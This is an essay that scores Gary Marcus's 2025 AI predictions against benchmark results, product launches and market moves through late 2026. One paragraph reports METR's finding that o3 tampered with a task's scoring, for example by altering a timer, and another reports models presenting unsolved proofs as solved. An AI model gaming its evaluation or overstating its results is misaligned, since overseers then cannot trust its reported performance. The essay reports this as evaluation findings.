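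o3-mini averaged 0.9 points out of 42, and o1-pro, which cost over $200 to run, averaged 1.2. The team later tested the released version of o3, which scored 9.1. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, scored 12.6. The models almost always presented the problem as solved, though o3 twice wrote that it could not produce a rigorous proof. Many also put a final answer in a box when the problem didn't ask for one. Petrov and colleagues attributed this to training that rewards models for final answers that a program can find and check.

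This result is better evidence for Marcus's argument about distribution shift than anything in his December post. The models had been trained on mathematics with checkable answers, and their skill transferred poorly to a related kind of mathematics. Marcus cited the result in his April essay.

Four months later, at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, which about 11% of the contestants won. The olympiad's organisers certified Google's result, while OpenAI ran its own test and hired its own judges. Neither model was on sale, and Altman said OpenAI's would not be for "many months", according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Publicly available models did much worse. They all scored below 40% in *MathArena* (2025), and o3 averaged no more than 7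 points.

In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the gold medals "awfully impressive". They noted that neither company had explained its methods, and saw little reason to assume that those methods would work on other kinds of problems. Google had said that it trained its model further on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints. That fits Marcus's view that companies make progress where they can foresee the problems. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes a post in which OpenAI's Alexander Wei described a different approach, which used "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computation at test time, with no narrow method for the task.

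Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were less of a leap than they seemed, because the five problems both models solved were easy or medium by olympiad standards and the sixth, which both failed, was exceptionally hard. On this reading the gain was in reliability, since models like o3-mini already had much of the necessary ability in March. That gain was still awkward for Marcus, who had doubted the models' reliability. His December post had treated automatic checking as what set mathematics and code apart from open-ended tasks, but no program can automatically check a proof written in ordinary language, and each model had only one submission per problem. The models therefore showed that a lack of automatic checking is not a firm barrier, though they did not show that they could handle tasks nobody can foresee, because the olympiad has a familiar format.

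### Invented facts and rigged scores

Outside mathematics, the most useful evidence on o3's reliability came from OpenAI itself. Its system card, a report on safety tests published with the model in April, includes results for two sets of factual questions meant to elicit hallucinations.

| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA (facts about people) | correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
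| | hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| | hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor, o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and so more right and more wrong ones. The results support this explanation. If the rates of right and wrong answers are both shares of all questions, as they appear to be, o1 left about 37% of questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. Per 100 questions, o3 therefore attempted about 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. When it lacked the right answer, o3 was less likely than o1 to leave the question unanswered.

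The card also summarises tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which was better than any other public model and ahead of METR's projections. METR also found that o3 cheated in roughly 1% of attempts. In a task that involved making code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by changing the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time.

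Marcus correctly forecast that the new model would be reliable only for some kinds of problems. The two safer forecasts he made with it before the stream were also right.

### Price and use

Marcus had also predicted that few companies, and even fewer consumers, would adopt o3 widely in 2025 because of its price and lack of robustness. OpenAI launched o3 for developers at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. On 10 June it cut both prices by 80%, to $2 and $8. At those rates, most businesses had little reason to avoid the model because of price.

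Consumers largely ignored o3, as Marcus predicted. In August 2025 Altman said that before GPT-5 came out, 7% of ChatGPT's Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of its free users used a reasoning model on a given day (quoted in Willison, 2025). These figures cover all of OpenAI's reasoning models, so o3's share was smaller. Marcus was probably wrong about the cause, because Plus subscribers paid a flat $20 a month and could use o3 within their limits at no extra cost. They had to choose it from a menu of confusingly named models, though, and Willison took the figures to show how few people ever did. GPT-5 made ChatGPT choose for them, and within days of its launch, daily use of reasoning models had risen to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers. Altman gave no figures for companies, so Marcus's prediction about them is harder to judge.

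The price of matching o3-preview's performance fell even faster than the price of o3. In December 2025 ARC Prize tested GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task. ARC Prize estimated that o3-preview's larger run cost about $4,500 per task, so a slightly better score had become about 390 times cheaper in a year (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5.2*). The ratio depends on an assumed price for o3-preview, and the newer model may have benefited from ARC material in its training data. Still, Marcus had imagined a thousandfold cut as a generous hypothetical, and OpenAI achieved much of that cut within twelve months. The new price was about twice the $5 that ARC Prize had paid people.

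### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman promised that using it would be like talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, more than three times the score of the released version of o3 but below the roughly 16% of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 65.7% at 51 cents a task, still below o3-preview's score.

Fast Company (2025) reported that the public reaction to GPT-5 was muted, and that many users were confused or angry that OpenAI had removed older models they were attached to. About 3,000 people signed a petition to get one of them back, and OpenAI gave in. In *GPT-5*, Marcus (2025) called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He granted that it was "not a terrible model" and had answered several of his first questions correctly, but he thought it barely better than Grok 4 and listed familiar failures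 in chess, images and reading.

In the same review, he wrote that the prediction he "got most deeply wrong" was that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something truly remarkable. His December inference from the name o3 relied on that assumption, so it no longer held.

GPT-5's disappointing launch supported Marcus's forecast that 2025 might bring no "GPT-5 level" model, since his definition required a community consensus and there was plainly none in August. But that consensus depends partly on perception. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people who had followed each release noticed only the last improvement. The improvement over GPT-4o, which had scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, was large.

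Marcus had also expected only slight gains outside the areas where developers can create good synthetic data, but results from later in 2025 fit this prediction less well. In OpenAI's GDPval test, human experts compare a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, on tasks such as making presentations and spreadsheets. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of the comparisons. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). The tasks are well specified, so they are not open-ended in Marcus's full sense, but they cover a much wider range of work than the mathematics, code and puzzles in the o3 livestream.

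## The predictions scored, December 2025 to December 2026

Around the end of 2025, Marcus scored his own predictions and counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct, without naming the one he missed. His count excluded the eight he had made with medium or low confidence, though in the same post he claimed credit for some of them, such as the one about an underwhelming GPT-5. The table below scores eight predictions by what was true on 31 December 2025. The second prediction in the table comes from his post of 21 December 2024, which gave no confidence levels.

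| Prediction for 2025 | Confidence | Evidence at the deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | High | The best agent matched professionals on 2.5% of a set of freelance projects | Correct |
| People claim AGI without defining it | None given | An economist declared o3 to be AGI in April | Correct |
| No system solves more than four of the bet's ten tasks | High | Perhaps one solved | Correct |
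| Hallucinations persist; agents stay unreliable | High | o3 invented answers to a third of questions about people; agents failed nearly all the freelance projects | Correct |
| AI models bring in modest profits or none | High | One leading developer lost $42 billion | Correct |
| Valuations could start to fall | Medium | Oracle fell from a September peak, but there was no general fall | Wrong |
| Neurosymbolic AI becomes much more prominent | Medium | "Starting to rise", in Marcus's own words | Doubtful |
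| AI may play an important part in a large-scale cyberattack | Low | Hackers used an AI agent against about 30 organisations | Arguably correct |

The freelance figure comes from *Remote Labor Index*, in which Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The rate was 2.5%, too low for anyone to seriously claim that AI had the breadth of a working adult or that agents were reliable.

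The economist Tyler Cowen wrote on the day OpenAI released o3 that he thought it was AGI. He didn't define AGI, saying instead that he knew it when he saw it.

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor, who grades AI forecasts every year, rated Marcus's prediction about the bet's tasks correct. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but not any four of the ten. Taylor is not a reflexive sceptic, and in the same review she marked one of her own forecasts from 2023 false because it had underestimated language models.

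The profits prediction also holds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, increased its revenue twelvefold in 2025 and still lost $42 billion, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026). Marcus predicted only that valuations "could" fall, which is almost impossible to prove wrong, but in his own review he treated the fall as still to come, writing that valuations "may go up before they fall".

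The prediction of a "large-scale" cyberattack is the hardest to score because the term is subjective. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to have Chinese state backing had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The AI did most of the work. Its results also included passwords that did not work, which is evidence for the prediction about hallucinations.

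### How much the score is worth

A high score means little if the predictions were almost certain to come true. One check is to ask whether an informed person would have bet on the opposite of each prediction. Marcus predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue and that hallucinations would persist. Hardly anyone expected all the lawsuits to end within a year or developers to eliminate hallucinations entirely, so he deserves little credit for being right.

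Other items have the reverse problem, because both the prediction and its opposite seem to fit. Marcus wrote that companies would experiment with AI but remain tentative about using it on a large scale. Critics could cite how many companies were buying AI, and supporters could cite how many were still running trials. Without a number for "tentative", this evidence can't settle the question. The prediction about the bet's tasks does best on this check, because its opposite is a system that does five of the ten, and Taylor easily decided that none existed.

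Still, some people disagreed with the safest prediction. Taylor rated Musk's forecast of smarter-than-human AI mostly false, but cautioned that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar reward) in 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor rated the last three forecasts false, Amodei's "in the relevant sense", since the number of lines is a poor measure of who did the work.

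Marcus did better than all of them, but they were easy to beat because, as Taylor noted, people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to be those who expect the most from AI. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts from a broader group in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while AI experts had expected too little, and the public and skilled general forecasters had been further off. A sceptic could therefore forecast better than Musk in 2025 and still misjudge how fast AI was moving.

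Todd has also charged that models soon do what Marcus says they cannot. This matters for Marcus's underlying argument about what this kind of AI is good for, which the events of 2026 tested much harder than the deadline did. It doesn't change how the predictions score, because events in 2026 cannot make a prediction about 2025 wrong.

### Closed tests in 2026

The released o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By 17 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists it at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test released only that year.

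ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out by experimenting what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan a way to reach it. People can solve every game. When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1%, as R&D World reports. The next generation did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July, and GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the test in September.

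Astra's score depended heavily on the software connecting it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two versions of this software. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. The other uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. With these, Astra scored as high as 99.9%, and at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. Limited memory therefore caused much of what had looked like a limit on reasoning. ARC Prize reports both scores, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

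Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when run with OpenAI's memory features and maximum effort. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games, and acknowledged that this had not happened.

ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It wrote that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and lack the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so the caveat predates Astra's result. But Chollet's own test for AGI relied on tasks that ordinary people find easy. The ideas ARC Prize is now exploring for its next benchmark include open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, neither of which ordinary people find easy.

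Todd reports that models also improved at mathematics, reaching 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, up from o3-preview's 25%. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted 32% by the end of the year. On Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98%.

### Marcus on Astra and the mathematics

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the model "pretty impressive" and relayed reports that it was a genuine advance. He applied his December 2024 argument to this much stronger model, expecting it to do best where answers can be checked and to have "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks.

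He also claimed vindication. For nearly a decade he had argued that AI needs symbolic world models, meaning explicit descriptions of the objects in a situation and the rules they follow. Astra wrote such descriptions as it played. One of its notes for a game with extendable coloured parts reads:

```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the line is a plan to change the lengths of the parts in that order. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, Astra also wrote maze solvers, planners and programs that checked its predictions against what happened.

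This supports half of what Marcus has argued, since explicit symbols seem to help with unfamiliar problems. But in neurosymbolic AI, engineers were supposed to build the symbols in, and Astra seems to have invented its shorthand by itself. If a trained network can invent symbols when it needs them, engineers may not have to build them in, which is closer to what Marcus's opponents believed. Astra's inner workings are not public, as Marcus complained, so he may still prove right about the design too.

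He was equally torn a month later, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems (figures from Retraction Watch). In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, "with no generality whatsoever". He objected that OpenAI had not described its method or its failure rate.

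Zvi later reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven. That success rate would be low for a product, but it is remarkably high for open research problems. The single prompts are also evidence that OpenAI didn't tailor its method to each problem, though they don't show whether the skill extends beyond mathematics.

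### Open-ended work

The Remote Labor Index is more useful for that, since its projects are varied and people judge the results. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, up from 2.5% for the best agent thirteen months earlier. GPT-6 Astra got about 21%.

The model that beat nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game fell short of a professional on about four in five freelance projects. Marcus had predicted just this kind of gap, but not how fast it would narrow. Scores rose sixteenfold in little over a year, which should not have happened if the lack of practice data for such tasks were a firm barrier. Either skills from checkable tasks carry over, or developers have found ways to train on work that only people can grade, and both would weaken his argument.

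Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) also supports him. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

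GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of Epoch's standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The benchmark scores alone would not have shown this large difference in how useful the models were. Marcus made the same complaint about the o3 demo, and here a measurement supports it. However, the tasks are few and come from one organisation, and an average of 65% is far from failure.

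### Who says it is AGI

In his review of 2025, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and doubted that many people would publicly disagree. But at Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets this as a claim about history rather than a formal declaration. On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

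Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's post was closer to marketing than to measurement, but also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI, but when Astra appeared, he turned to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues including Marcus, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and general knowledge. By its measure, GPT-5 was a little under 60% of the way to AGI.

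The ten tasks are ten months older than the definition Marcus co-wrote, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra. But they are the wrong test for answering Huang, because Marcus and Brundage had agreed only on what success would show, not on what failure would show, and most well-educated adults will never write a Pulitzer-level book. Scoring Astra on the definition would have answered Huang more directly.

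### The bet

In early September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The task an AI is most likely to have succeeded at since then is translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

That same month Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October Axiom Math followed with a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom's agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

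Both jobs were far larger than anything the bet requires, but people supervised them, and a single failure on any of the 20 papers would lose the bet. It would still be surprising if current systems could not come close to 20 out of 20.

The judges are not known to have ruled. Even if Brundage wins this task, he needs seven more by the end of 2027, including at least one of the book, screenplay and discovery tasks.

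### The market

Marcus's forecast of falling valuations came true in November 2026, more than ten months after its deadline. Scripps News' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that shares tied to AI data centres dropped sharply on 5 November. A week later, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal and the company's shares tumbled (ABC News, *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, 2026). By 17 November, Nvidia was about 35% below the record it had set in October. Oracle was about 65% below its 2025 peak, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had lost more than 73%, according to *AI股崩盘只是开始？* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

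In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus said the numbers looked like a bubble popping, and admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". His explanation for the fall was that the companies building the models still made no reliable profit and depended on Nvidia's money. The scandal complicates this explanation, but it can't be the whole cause because the fall had begun before it.

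Three days later, in *Game over, man?* (2026), he wondered whether enough "hopeful suckers" remained to buy Anthropic's shares, which were about to go on sale. There were enough buyers for Anthropic to raise a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% above their offer price on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows. Marcus was closer to right about the price, since the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, far less than the $2 trillion it had hoped for.

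Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and US stocks had their best day since April 2025, but the market was still $5 trillion below its peak (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, 2026). AI shares fell again the next day (The New Indian Express, *Wall Street's sugar high quickly disappears as Nvidia and other AI stocks*, 2026). They were recovering by 1 December (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026), but technology shares lost another 3.8% on 4 December (24/7 Wall St., *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally*, 2026).

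Marcus had also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble. Oracle's stock fits that prediction, but Nvidia's, the most important AI stock, hit a record high in October 2026.
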